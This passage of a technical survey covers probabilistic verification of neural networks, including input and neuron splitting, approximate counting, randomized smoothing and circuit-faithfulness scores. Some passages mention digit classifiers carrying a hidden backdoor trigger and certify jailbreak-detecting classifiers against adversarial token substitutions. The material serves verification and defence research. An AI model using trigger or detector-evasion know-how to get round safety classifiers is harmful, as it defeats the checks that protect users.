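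The same paper directly measures the effect of adding inputs. In its MiniACSIncome benchmark, the task is to verify whether a network of ten neurons predicts incomes above $50,000 at sufficiently similar rates for men and women. The network has one to eight inputs, and D is fitted to US census data. The algorithm took less than 30 minutes with seven inputs but more than an hour with eight. Increasing the network to 10,000 neurons had little effect on the running time. The paper cautions that the larger networks' decision boundaries may have been no more complicated, since the extra neurons brought no benefit on this task.

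For failures this common, random sampling takes far less work than a proof and still gives very high confidence. If about 1,430 of 100,000 random inputs fail on network 4,3, as one would expect, the violation probability is below about 1.7%, with an error probability of one in a billion. Such a small network can process those inputs in seconds, and the resulting bound is slightly tighter than the upper bound that took an hour to prove.

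The comparison between sampling and splitting changes when failures are rare. Certifying by sampling that the violation probability is below one in a billion, at 95% confidence, takes about three billion samples with no violations. When the inputs are continuous, no finite sample can show that the probability is zero. The computation needed for splitting depends on the shape of the boundary rather than on how rare failures are, and if the verifier can prove every piece safe, the upper bound on the violation probability is zero.

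### Choosing better cuts

Uniform cuts waste effort by dividing large safe areas into small pieces. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to choose better cuts. The algorithm takes the most probable undecided piece and runs the network on a mixture of samples from D and uniform samples within it. It keeps mainly the points whose outputs are close to the safety limit and fits a regression tree to them. The tree divides the piece into boxes, with cuts that tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. CROWN then classifies each box, or "hull", as safe, unsafe or undecided. The samples only guide the cuts, so an unlucky sample makes the algorithm slower but can't make the bounds false.

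They assume Gaussian inputs, search a bounded box containing more than 99.999% of the probability, and leave the part outside the box undecided. On nine ACAS Xu networks, they took 47 to 386 seconds on a GPU and left gaps of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points between the lower and upper bounds. ProbStar, which traces sets of inputs through the network, took 145 to 747 seconds and left gaps of 4.6 to 12.0 points.

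Plain branch and bound, which always cut the longest side in half, reached the two-hour limit on all nine networks. Its bounds were valid throughout, but they did not reach the stopping threshold in time. A second experiment used versions of the networks with a smooth activation function and recorded the bounds after at most 30 minutes. The gaps between the bounds were 1.6 to 23.2 points for plain branch and bound and 1.4 to 7.8 points for the regression trees. Neither experiment compared the regression trees with the full algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, because plain branch and bound lacked the rule they recommend for choosing which input to cut.

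Better cuts don't remove the problem of dimension. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gaps ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. ProbStar's were wider, at 36 to 83 points, but a gap of 65 points is still too wide to show much about whether the controller is safe. These runs took only 13 to 34 seconds because the algorithm stopped splitting pieces with a probability below one in a thousand. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

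### Splitting on neuron states

An image has too many pixels to split the input space along each one. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, instead split the problem into cases by whether a neuron's weighted sum is negative, as formal verifiers do. The number of cases then depends on how many neurons have an uncertain sign rather than on the number of inputs.

In the two-neuron example, this approach gives the exact answer after four cases. When both sums are positive, y equals 2x₁, and the violations fill 18.75% of the square. When only one sum is positive, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and each of these cases adds 6.25%. When both are negative, y is zero, which adds nothing. The total is 31.25%. Splitting the input into squares can't give this exact total, because squares never exactly fit the slanted parts of the boundary.

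However, slanted pieces make the probabilities harder to compute. The probability of a box is often a simple product, but a piece with many slanted sides in hundreds of dimensions generally has no such formula. Boetius and colleagues avoided splitting on neurons for this reason. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their algorithm is sound if it uses the exact probabilities. In their experiments, they estimate each probability from 100,000 random samples, so the reported results hold only with high confidence. By their calculation, this confidence exceeds 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems they settled. The calculation replaces unknown variances with estimates and doesn't correct for checking the result repeatedly and stopping once it looks decisive.

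The experiments ask whether a network keeps the correct label ahead of one rival label with at least 95% probability when small Gaussian noise is added to an image. Each problem had a limit of 120 seconds on a GPU. The table gives the share of problems settled on some of the benchmarks, using the better of the paper's two rules for choosing neurons:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Splitting on inputs | Splitting on neurons |
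|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 4 inputs (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Digits, two layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 33% | 100% |
| Digits, convolutional, 32 channels | 784 | 0% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

The results support splitting on neurons when there are many inputs, but they don't show that it is better than sampling the network directly. At 99.99% confidence, 180 samples without a failure are enough to certify a success probability of 95%. With 100,000 direct samples, the number the algorithm uses for each probability it estimates, sampling would settle whether a network meets that threshold unless its true success probability were within about 0.3 percentage points of 95%. Wang and Tsiotras use a sampling tool as the ground truth in their small test cases. With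 proved bounds in place of the estimated probabilities, splitting on neurons would offer something that sampling can't.

### Following the distribution through the layers

Some methods find the violation probability by computing the distribution of the network's outputs. A linear layer turns Gaussian inputs into Gaussian outputs, so the distribution is easy to compute before the first ReLU. The ReLU then sets all negative values to zero, and later layers mix many of the resulting values, which depend on one another. The exact distribution soon becomes too complicated to write down, so these methods approximate it.

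*Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) represents a distribution as a sum of simple curves, or as a few cluster centres that each carry some probability. Its examples have one or two inputs and a single linear layer. The paper doesn't bound the approximation error, so the result is an estimate and not a certificate.

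*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (2025) replaces the distribution with a finite set of weighted points and bounds the error, measured as the Wasserstein distance between the approximate and true results. In its simplest form, this distance is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The experiments cover systems with up to ten dimensions.

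A bound on W gives a bound on the violation probability through Markov's inequality. If a true output is unsafe, then either its approximate counterpart lies within a distance r of the unsafe set, or the two are more than r apart. The second case has probability at most W/r. Hence

Pr[true output is unsafe] ≤ Pr[approximate output is within r of the unsafe set] + W/r.

With W = 0.001 and r = 0.1, the last term adds one percentage point. For it to add no more than one in a million at the same r, W would have to be at most 10^-7. So a good approximation of the whole distribution can still be too coarse for rare failures.

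### Approximate counting

Baluta and colleagues count violations with a solver for logical formulas. Their tool, NPAQ, handles binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose neurons are either on or off. It translates the network and property into a formula, and each input to be counted corresponds to exactly one assignment of the input bits that satisfies the formula.

There may be too many solutions to list, so the counter divides the input space at random and counts the solutions in only one part. It typically does this by requiring a random selection of input bits to contain an even number of ones, which removes about half the solutions. If there are 2^60 solutions, 54 such conditions leave about 64, which a solver can list one by one. Multiplying that count by 2^54 gives an estimate of the total. The counter repeats this with new random conditions to increase confidence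 in the estimate.

By default, NPAQ's count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% confidence. The researchers applied it to 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, using a uniform D. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. Some of these problems had as many as 2^96 possible inputs. Reducing the error factor from 1.8 to 1.1 took about 16 times longer on three fairness problems.

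Some of these problems can be solved by simpler methods. In the robustness problems, the task was to count how many pictures with up to five flipped pixels out of 100 a network misclassifies. There are at most about 75 million pictures to check, so running these small networks on all of them would give the exact count in minutes. NPAQ timed out on 26 of these problems. In the three fairness problems, the solutions made up roughly 0.1% to 2% of the input space, so about 150,000 random inputs would be enough to estimate any of the counts to within 10% with 80% confidence. Approximate counting is most useful when the input space is too large to enumerate and failures are too rare to estimate by sampling. Its running time didn't depend noticeably on how common the solutions were.

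### Certain bounds and confident ones

Papers on probabilistic verification often use the word "guarantee" both for bounds that hold with certainty and for bounds that hold with high confidence. These are some of the largest problems from the main papers:

| Source | Problem | Inputs | D | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boetius and colleagues | Fairness of income predictions | 7 (8 timed out) | Fitted to census data | Certain |
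| Li and colleagues | Rocket landing | 9 | Gaussian | Certain |
| Wang and Tsiotras | Image classification | 3,072 | Gaussian noise around one image | Mostly above 99.99% confidence |
| Baluta and colleagues | Digit classifier with a hidden trigger | 96 | Uniform over black-and-white pixels | 80% confidence, within a factor of 1.8 |

The bounds that hold with certainty are for problems with fewer than ten inputs, while the larger problems all have statistical guarantees. Other recent work also trades certainty for scale. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) considers sound methods unsuitable for quantitative verification because they scale poorly, and proposes a probabilistic method for finding the preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a given output. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses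 approximate preimages to train safety certificates for control systems, with probabilistic guarantees on how much of the true preimage they cover. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* samples the values inside a network to get narrower ranges than a sound method can prove, then uses those ranges in the usual linear bounds. It can provide information on competition queries that formal verifiers leave unsettled, but only at a stated confidence level.

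Letting fewer inputs vary can make larger networks manageable to analyse. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) extend preimage methods to convolutional image classifiers under attacks that cover part of a picture with a sticker. They estimate the proportion of inputs that meet the specification. Because the rest of the picture stays fixed, their estimate covers changes to one picture, not the distribution of pictures a camera would take.

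### What a checker must redo

A certificate from input splitting consists of the network, the formula for D and a list of boxes marked safe or unsafe. A checker must confirm that no two boxes overlap, bound the network's output over each box again, and add up the boxes' probabilities. It can ignore the pieces that the search examined but failed to decide. In the two-input example, the search ran CROWN on 28 squares, but a checker needs to verify only the 16 decided ones. The 10 safe squares are enough to check the upper bound on the violation probability alone.

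As in ordinary formal verification, a large proof takes a long time to check, and rounding errors can make it wrong. Boetius and colleagues don't account for these errors when they add up probabilities, though they say one could extend their method to do so.

Approximate counts are harder to check. The checker can easily verify a list of solutions in one random part of the input space, but also needs proof that the list is complete. As with random samples, the random conditions that select this part must come from the checker or a public seed.

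### Why D needs a formula

To add up the boxes, a verifier has to know the probability of each one. When the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is a product:

Pr[aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i] = Π (Fᵢ(bᵢ) − Fᵢ(aᵢ)),

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that input i is at most t. Boetius and colleagues can also use mixtures of such distributions and Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on one another. For correlated Gaussian inputs, they add a linear layer in front of the network that turns independent Gaussian numbers into correlated ones.

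Photographs and user prompts have no known formula of this kind. A dataset provides examples from the distribution but not the probability of a box, and a small box in the space of images will usually contain no examples. A uniform distribution gives every box a known probability, but almost all uniformly random pictures are noise, so the result isn't the probability of failure on real photographs. Baluta and colleagues saw the effect of this choice when they tested networks with a hidden trigger, a pattern of pixels that makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer. The trigger's success rate over all possible pictures containing it could differ considerably from its rate on test pictures.

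Developers can fit a formula for the input distribution to data, but then the bound is certain only for the fitted distribution. Let τ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the fitted and true distributions give to any event. A proved upper bound u then implies only that the true violation probability is at most u + τ. If u is one in a million and τ is 1%, the proof guarantees only that the violation probability in use is at most about 1%. Estimating τ also requires samples from the true distribution, so the final claim again depends on statistics.

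A generator network that turns Gaussian noise into images could provide an explicit D. One could then verify the generator and classifier as a single network that takes the noise as input. The verifier would have to handle a larger network, usually with far more than nine inputs, and the result would apply to generated images instead of real ones.

For text, a language model can provide the formula for the distribution, since it gives every text an explicit probability, the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The total probability of all texts that begin with the same words is also easy to compute. BEAVER proves bounds on the probability of a bad answer under a distribution of this kind, the one the tested model defines over its own answers. Using such a distribution for prompts would also require proving that a model behaves well on every prompt with a given beginning,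 which formal verifiers cannot do for full language models.

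## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains a worst-case claim from random samples. It uses noise with a simple, known distribution because nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs a classifier f on each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often. The share of copies that get each label is a distributional fact about f. A theorem converts these shares into a distance within which no change to the input can alter the returned label.

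### The theorem and its proof

Let ε be a list of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, one for each number in the input. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr[f(x + ε) = c].

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee for g. Suppose f gives the label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and gives any other label with probability at most pB, where pB is no larger than pA. Then g returns A for every input closer to x than

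R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Distance is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change each of 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 256 levels in an image file.

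The proof works because the cloud of noisy copies around x overlaps with the cloud around any nearby input x + δ. With only two labels, "dog" and "cat", it goes as follows:

1. All we know about f is that it labels at least a share pA of the copies of x "dog". Among all classifiers that fit this description, look for the one that says "dog" least often on copies of x + δ.
2. For each possible noisy image z, divide its probability density as a copy of x + δ by its density as a copy of x. For Gaussian noise this ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance.
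3. The worst classifier uses up its quota of "dog" labels on the images with the lowest ratio. These are all the images on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart.
4. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x. It is closer to x + δ by the length of δ, so the worst classifier labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the new copies "dog".
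5. This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With more than two labels, the same argument also limits how much another label's share can grow. Comparing that share with the top label's share gives the formula for R.

The proof makes no assumption about f, so f can be a network of any size and design. The radius is the largest that pA and pB alone can guarantee, because the worst classifier in step 3 exists. The smoothed version of a particular network may be robust well beyond that radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, even though the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius for it.

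### Certifying one picture

For the small colour picture of a dog from the section on formal verification, with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' procedure first runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that label. Using the same copies for both steps would mean choosing the label after seeing its count.

Suppose f labels 90,000 copies "dog". With a failure chance of 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on pA is 0.897. The procedure sets pB to 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA), or 0.5 × 1.265 = 0.63. At a distance of 0.5, the worst possible f would still label 60% of the copies "dog".

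Changing each of the picture's 3,072 numbers by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.43. The certified ball therefore contains the whole cube that a formal verifier would have to check for changes of up to 2/255 per number, although the certificate applies to g, not f.

The radius depends on the count like this:

| Copies labelled "dog" | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
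| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 98,000 | 0.979 | 1.01 |
| 99,900 | 0.99865 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

The last row gives the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify, 3.81σ. Even if f labelled every possible image "dog", so that the true radius was infinite, 100,000 unanimous copies would show only that pA is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which corresponds to 3.81 standard deviations. Drawing more copies increases this limit very slowly because the tail of a Gaussian is so thin. A radius of 4σ takes at least 218,000 copies, 5σ takes 24 million, and 6σ takes 7 billion.

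Increasing σ raises the limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were right 67% of the time at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

### Three claims in one percentage

Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. This figure is an average over 500 test photographs. For each photograph that counts towards the 49%, the procedure makes the worst-case claim that g gives the correct label to every image in the ball. The probability that it makes such a claim falsely is at most 0.1%, over the draw of the noise.

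The confidence level applies to one photograph at a time. Over 500 photographs, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 39%. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the published figure of 49% "approximate" and give a formula that corrects it. The corrected figure is at least 48.4%, with 95% confidence.

Even if all 245 certificates are true, 245 successes out of 500 show only that g is correct and robust on at least about 45% of new photographs from the same source, again at 95% confidence. Certifying each new photograph takes another 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware.

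Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 photographs at that rate takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. They train a surrogate network to predict the shares of the vote from the clean image in a single run. To correct for overconfident predictions, they run the full sampling procedure on a set of held-out images, measure how far the surrogate overshoots, and subtract a safety margin from all later predictions. The certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 queries the method has saved as much compute as its training used.

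However, the surrogate's guarantee does not cover images chosen by an attacker. In the original procedure, only the noise is random, so the 99.9% guarantee holds for any image, including one an attacker has chosen. Park and colleagues guarantee their radius with a stated probability only for an image drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones. An attacker who finds an image on which the surrogate is overconfident can get a false certificate every time they submit it.

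### Denoisers

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images because it was not trained on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy photographs. The alternative is to put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any classifier f, including the denoiser and classifier combined.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they can already denoise. The paper combined a diffusion model and a classifier that others had trained, and certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5 without further training. This was 14 percentage points above the previous record for any method.

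The denoiser sometimes misjudges the noise and produces an image unlike anything the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for noise that causes especially bad errors and trains the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares this method's certified accuracy on ImageNet with Cohen and colleagues' original results. The middle column shows Hedayatnia and colleagues' figures for Carlini and colleagues' method with a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images.

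| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues' method, fine-tuned | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The improvement since 2019 is large, but the most recent gains are less certain. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 photographs, so the 95% confidence interval for their 74% result is 64% to 82%. They also used 10,000 noisy copies per photograph, which lowers the maximum certifiable radius to 3.2σ. At σ = 1, a photograph reaches a radius of 3 only if at most three of its 10,000 copies get a different label.

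More elaborate denoising has brought mixed results. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra denoising steps add randomness of their own. Voting over five denoised versions of each noisy image raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy.

### Smoothing for text

Gaussian noise can't be added to a word, so smoothing has to take a different form for language models. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls this a fundamental obstacle to carrying over the theory from images. One solution is to delete words at random. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that deletion alone can protect against deletions, insertions and substitutions because it often reduces two different texts to the same shorter text.

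Suppose each word disappears with probability p, and an attacker substitutes r words. With probability p^r, all r of the altered words disappear, and what remains has the same distribution as if the attacker had done nothing. The share of the vote for label A can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. The label keeps its majority if

pA − (1 − p^r) > 1/2.

With p = 0.9 and pA = 0.95, this certifies up to five substitutions. Even a unanimous vote would certify only six. At this deletion rate, a text of 100 words keeps about ten. Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still make sense, so Huang and colleagues let the deletion rate depend on the length. They report that this enlarged the median certified region by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of 200 words with a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing one more substitution multiplies the number of covered texts by up to ten million,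 so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only roughly five more edits.

Other methods replace words instead of deleting them. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* smooths safety detectors, which are language models that label a prompt harmful or safe. It derives certificates by restating the Neyman–Pearson argument as a knapsack problem, the task of packing items of different weight and value into a bag. Each item is a possible altered text, with one probability under the original prompt and another under the attacked prompt. The worst possible detector gives the label "harmful" to the texts that are least likely under the attacked prompt.

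The certified changes are small. A detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o withstood an average of 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the prompt. A detector based on Llama-3-8B withstood an average of 6.41 when the attacker could change only a suffix, but the paper's own attacks use suffixes of 20 tokens. The certificates cover only the classifier's verdict, not what a language model writes in reply to a prompt that gets past the classifier.

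### Limits in high dimensions

Formal verifiers usually let every pixel change by up to a fixed amount, which is a limit in the ℓ∞ norm. The allowed changes form a cube. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that a ball of radius R contains this cube only if the change per input is at most R/√d, where d is the number of inputs. The certified radius of 0.63 from the worked example therefore allows each input to change by 2.9 levels in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, but by 0.4 levels in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which is less than the smallest change an image file can record.

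More noise can't make up for this. Changing every pixel of the larger photograph by 8 levels moves it a distance of 12.2. With 100,000 copies, the radius is at most 3.81σ, so reaching that distance would require a σ of at least 3.2, over three times the range from black to white.

Three papers from 2020 examined whether a different kind of noise would avoid the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* found similar limits for a family that includes Laplace and uniform noise. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues) proved that any noise that protects every possible base classifier must grow with the dimension until it drowns out the image. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* proved that no smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct answer can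 do better than order 1/√d, so Gaussian noise is optimal up to a constant factor.

These results apply only to methods that use no information about f except its vote, and a method that collects more information can in principle certify more. Cohen and colleagues also point out that a classifier can tolerate more noise on larger images. If a photograph has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. A classifier that does this can use a σ four times as large, which keeps the permitted change per pixel constant. This works only to the extent that the additional pixels repeat what their neighbours already show.

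### Smoothed explanations

The theorem applies to any function with a discrete output, including one that produces explanations. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) applies it to attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to a classifier's answer. An invisible change to the image can alter such a map completely, even if the answer stays the same.

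Anani and colleagues classify each pixel in a map by whether it is among the top K% of pixels. They compute the map for 100 noisy copies of the image and certify a pixel as "in" or "out" if they can establish that its probability of getting that answer exceeds a threshold τ. Otherwise they abstain. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.10 at their usual settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75.

They tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. To check whether the maps highlighted the right place, they put four photographs of different categories in a grid and measured how many of the certified pixels lay in the photograph that matched the label. Two methods, LRP and RISE, offered the best balance of stability and accuracy. Two gradient-based methods were among the most stable when applied to the network's last layer, but they located the right photograph no better than chance and produced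 nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image. A map that highlights the same pixels in every image can be certified as stable even if those pixels are irrelevant to the label.

Members of the same group later applied randomized smoothing to the search for circuits in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026). Adding or removing a few examples can change which components a search method selects, so they delete each example with probability 0.6, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if it has more than a 95% chance of being selected. The formula for deleted words then gives a radius of one, meaning that the decision should survive any single insertion, deletion or substitution in the dataset. With larger datasets they reached radii of up to 59.

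This guarantee is slightly weaker than the theorem states. One edit can lower a component's share of the vote by up to 40 points, from 95% to 55%. The component keeps its majority, but a new run on the edited dataset would abstain because 55% is below the threshold.

It also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. On ImageNet, the certified circuits for individual categories identified 95% of the pictures correctly, against 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network, so they were not reproducing the network's behaviour. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own category, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

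### The guarantee covers the vote, not the network

The smoothed classifier g is a vote over many runs of a neural network f and, in Cohen and colleagues' words, "is not itself a neural network". Its certificate guarantees nothing about f's output on any single input. If f labels the clean picture of the dog a cat, g's label and radius don't change, because a single picture has probability zero under Gaussian noise and so has no effect on the vote.

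Smoothing is hard to combine with interpretability because the robustness of the smoothed classifier g doesn't carry over to explanations of the base classifier f. Researchers usually study a network's activations on ordinary inputs, but g's output depends on f's activations on noisy inputs, which in high dimensions hardly ever resemble ordinary ones. A circuit that explains how f recognises dogs in clear photographs may not be the one that determines the majority vote. If the system uses a denoiser, much of the computation also happens in a separate network. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' system, the denoiser has 552 million weights and the classifier 87 million.

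One could instead smooth the explanation along with the network. Suppose a circuit gives a different label from f on at most 5% of the noisy copies of the dog picture. The circuit's share of "dog" votes is then at least 0.897 − 0.05, or 0.847, which gives a radius of 0.51. Within that distance, the smoothed circuit and the smoothed network provably give the same answer. This turns an average-case measurement of faithfulness into a worst-case claim, but the claim covers only the two votes and requires measuring the disagreement on noisy copies of this particular picture.

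Anyone who wants the guarantee in practice also has to deploy the vote. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure runs the vote on fewer copies and abstains if the vote is too close. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and abstained 12% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it took 15 seconds and abstained 1% of the time. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can't change the label that g assigns, but may be able to make the vote so close that the procedure abstains.

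### What a checker must redo

As with other sampling certificates, a checker has to repeat the work, using fresh noise or a public seed. The checker needs σ, the input and the weights of f, and must then run f on every noisy copy and recompute the bound. Checking a certified accuracy measured on 500 ImageNet photographs takes about 15 hours, at 110 seconds per photograph.

A rough check takes much less computation, unless the claimed radius is close to the limit. For the dog picture, a checker who draws 1,000 copies and sees 900 labelled "dog" gets a radius of 0.56, compared with 0.63 from 100,000 copies. But 1,000 copies can't confirm a radius above 1.23, or about 2.5σ, even if all of them are labelled "dog".

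## Claims about circuits, on average and in the worst case

The faithfulness formula from Shi and colleagues averages the gap between a circuit and the full model over a task's inputs. But the circuit's output also depends on the values that replace the ablated activations. In resample ablation, these values come from running the model on a second prompt x̃, called the corrupted prompt. Including them gives

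F = E[ d(M(x), C(x, x̃)) ], with x drawn from D and x̃ from a distribution of corrupted prompts,

where d measures the gap between two outputs.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the KL divergence Σ p ln(p/q) for d, where p is the model's probability for a token, q is the circuit's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the model is almost certain of one token, the divergence is roughly −ln q for that token. A divergence of 5 then means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.7%, and a divergence of 15 means about three in ten million.

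Their circuits are sets of connections between components. Each component in a transformer adds its output to a running total that later components read. To cut the connection from component X to component Y, the researchers subtract X's contribution from what Y reads and add X's contribution from the corrupted prompt. X can still send its normal output to other components.

### Causal scrubbing

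Ablating everything outside a circuit tests only whether the rest of the model matters, not what the components inside the circuit compute. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test explanations that cover both. If an explanation is right, certain activations should be interchangeable, so the method swaps them and measures whether the model's performance changes.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is above 3. The proposed explanation is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two answers, while component C and the third number don't matter. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the explanation is right, D should work equally well on (5, 6, 7) when it receives the output that A produced on (8, 0, 4), and the output of C can come from any input.

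The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset.
2. For each component that feeds the output and has a role in the explanation, draw a new input that gives this role the same value as the reference input does.
3. Treat the new input as the reference for that component, and repeat the previous step for the components that feed it.
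4. For components that the explanation calls unimportant, use activations from a random input.
5. Compute the model's output from the resulting mixture of activations.

The average performance over many such runs is the scrubbed expectation. If it is close to the model's ordinary average, the explanation passes.

This comparison is more lenient than an average gap because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the model has a loss of 0.2 on every input, while the scrubbed model has a loss of 0 on half of them and 0.4 on the rest. The two averages are equal, although the losses differ by 0.2 on every input. A wrong explanation can also pass because the test checks only which inputs a component treats as alike. In the example, the claim that A checks whether the first number is *at most* 3 would allow the same swaps. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't eliminate all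 incorrect hypotheses.

Redwood Research prefers resampling activations to setting them to zero or to their mean, because the claim under test is usually that a component carries no relevant information, not that the model would work without it. A resampled activation comes from another input, so it has a normal size and spread but no connection to the current answer. Zeros and means can put the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use. Geiger (2025) later placed causal scrubbing and circuit analysis within a common theory of causal abstraction, in which faithfulness is a matter of degree.

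### How the choice of score changes the verdict

An average score for a circuit depends on the dataset, the ablation, the measure of the gap, and the rule for combining the gaps. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyse similar choices for explanations that highlight the important parts of an input, and prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One criterion, sufficiency, measures whether the model's answer stays the same when only the highlighted words remain. Another, comprehensiveness, measures whether the answer loses support when those words are removed. If a film review contains both "excellent" and "superb", and either word is enough for a positive verdict, highlighting only "excellent" gets a perfect score for sufficiency and the worst score for comprehensiveness.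 A circuit can also score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness if another part of the model can do the same job.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence's template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A circuit found by averaging over both groups may therefore describe a mixture that the model doesn't use on any single prompt. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. Even new prompts from the same templates can lead to a different circuit, though the paper's improved search method reduces this variation.

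*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether faithfulness scores favour the better of two circuits of equal size. Some of the circuits were published ones with connections swapped in and out. The paper measured faithfulness by the average KL divergence on 100 prompts. It then judged each circuit by how often it gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, always using resample ablation. On the task of completing a range of years, where any valid year counted as correct, faithfulness favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and in 53.4% under zero ablation. In the pairs that zero ablation ranked wrongly, the favoured circuit scored 25.5 percentage points lower on the second test, on average. Some disagreement is expected when faithfulness is measured with zero ablation and the second test uses resampling, but this is a large loss.

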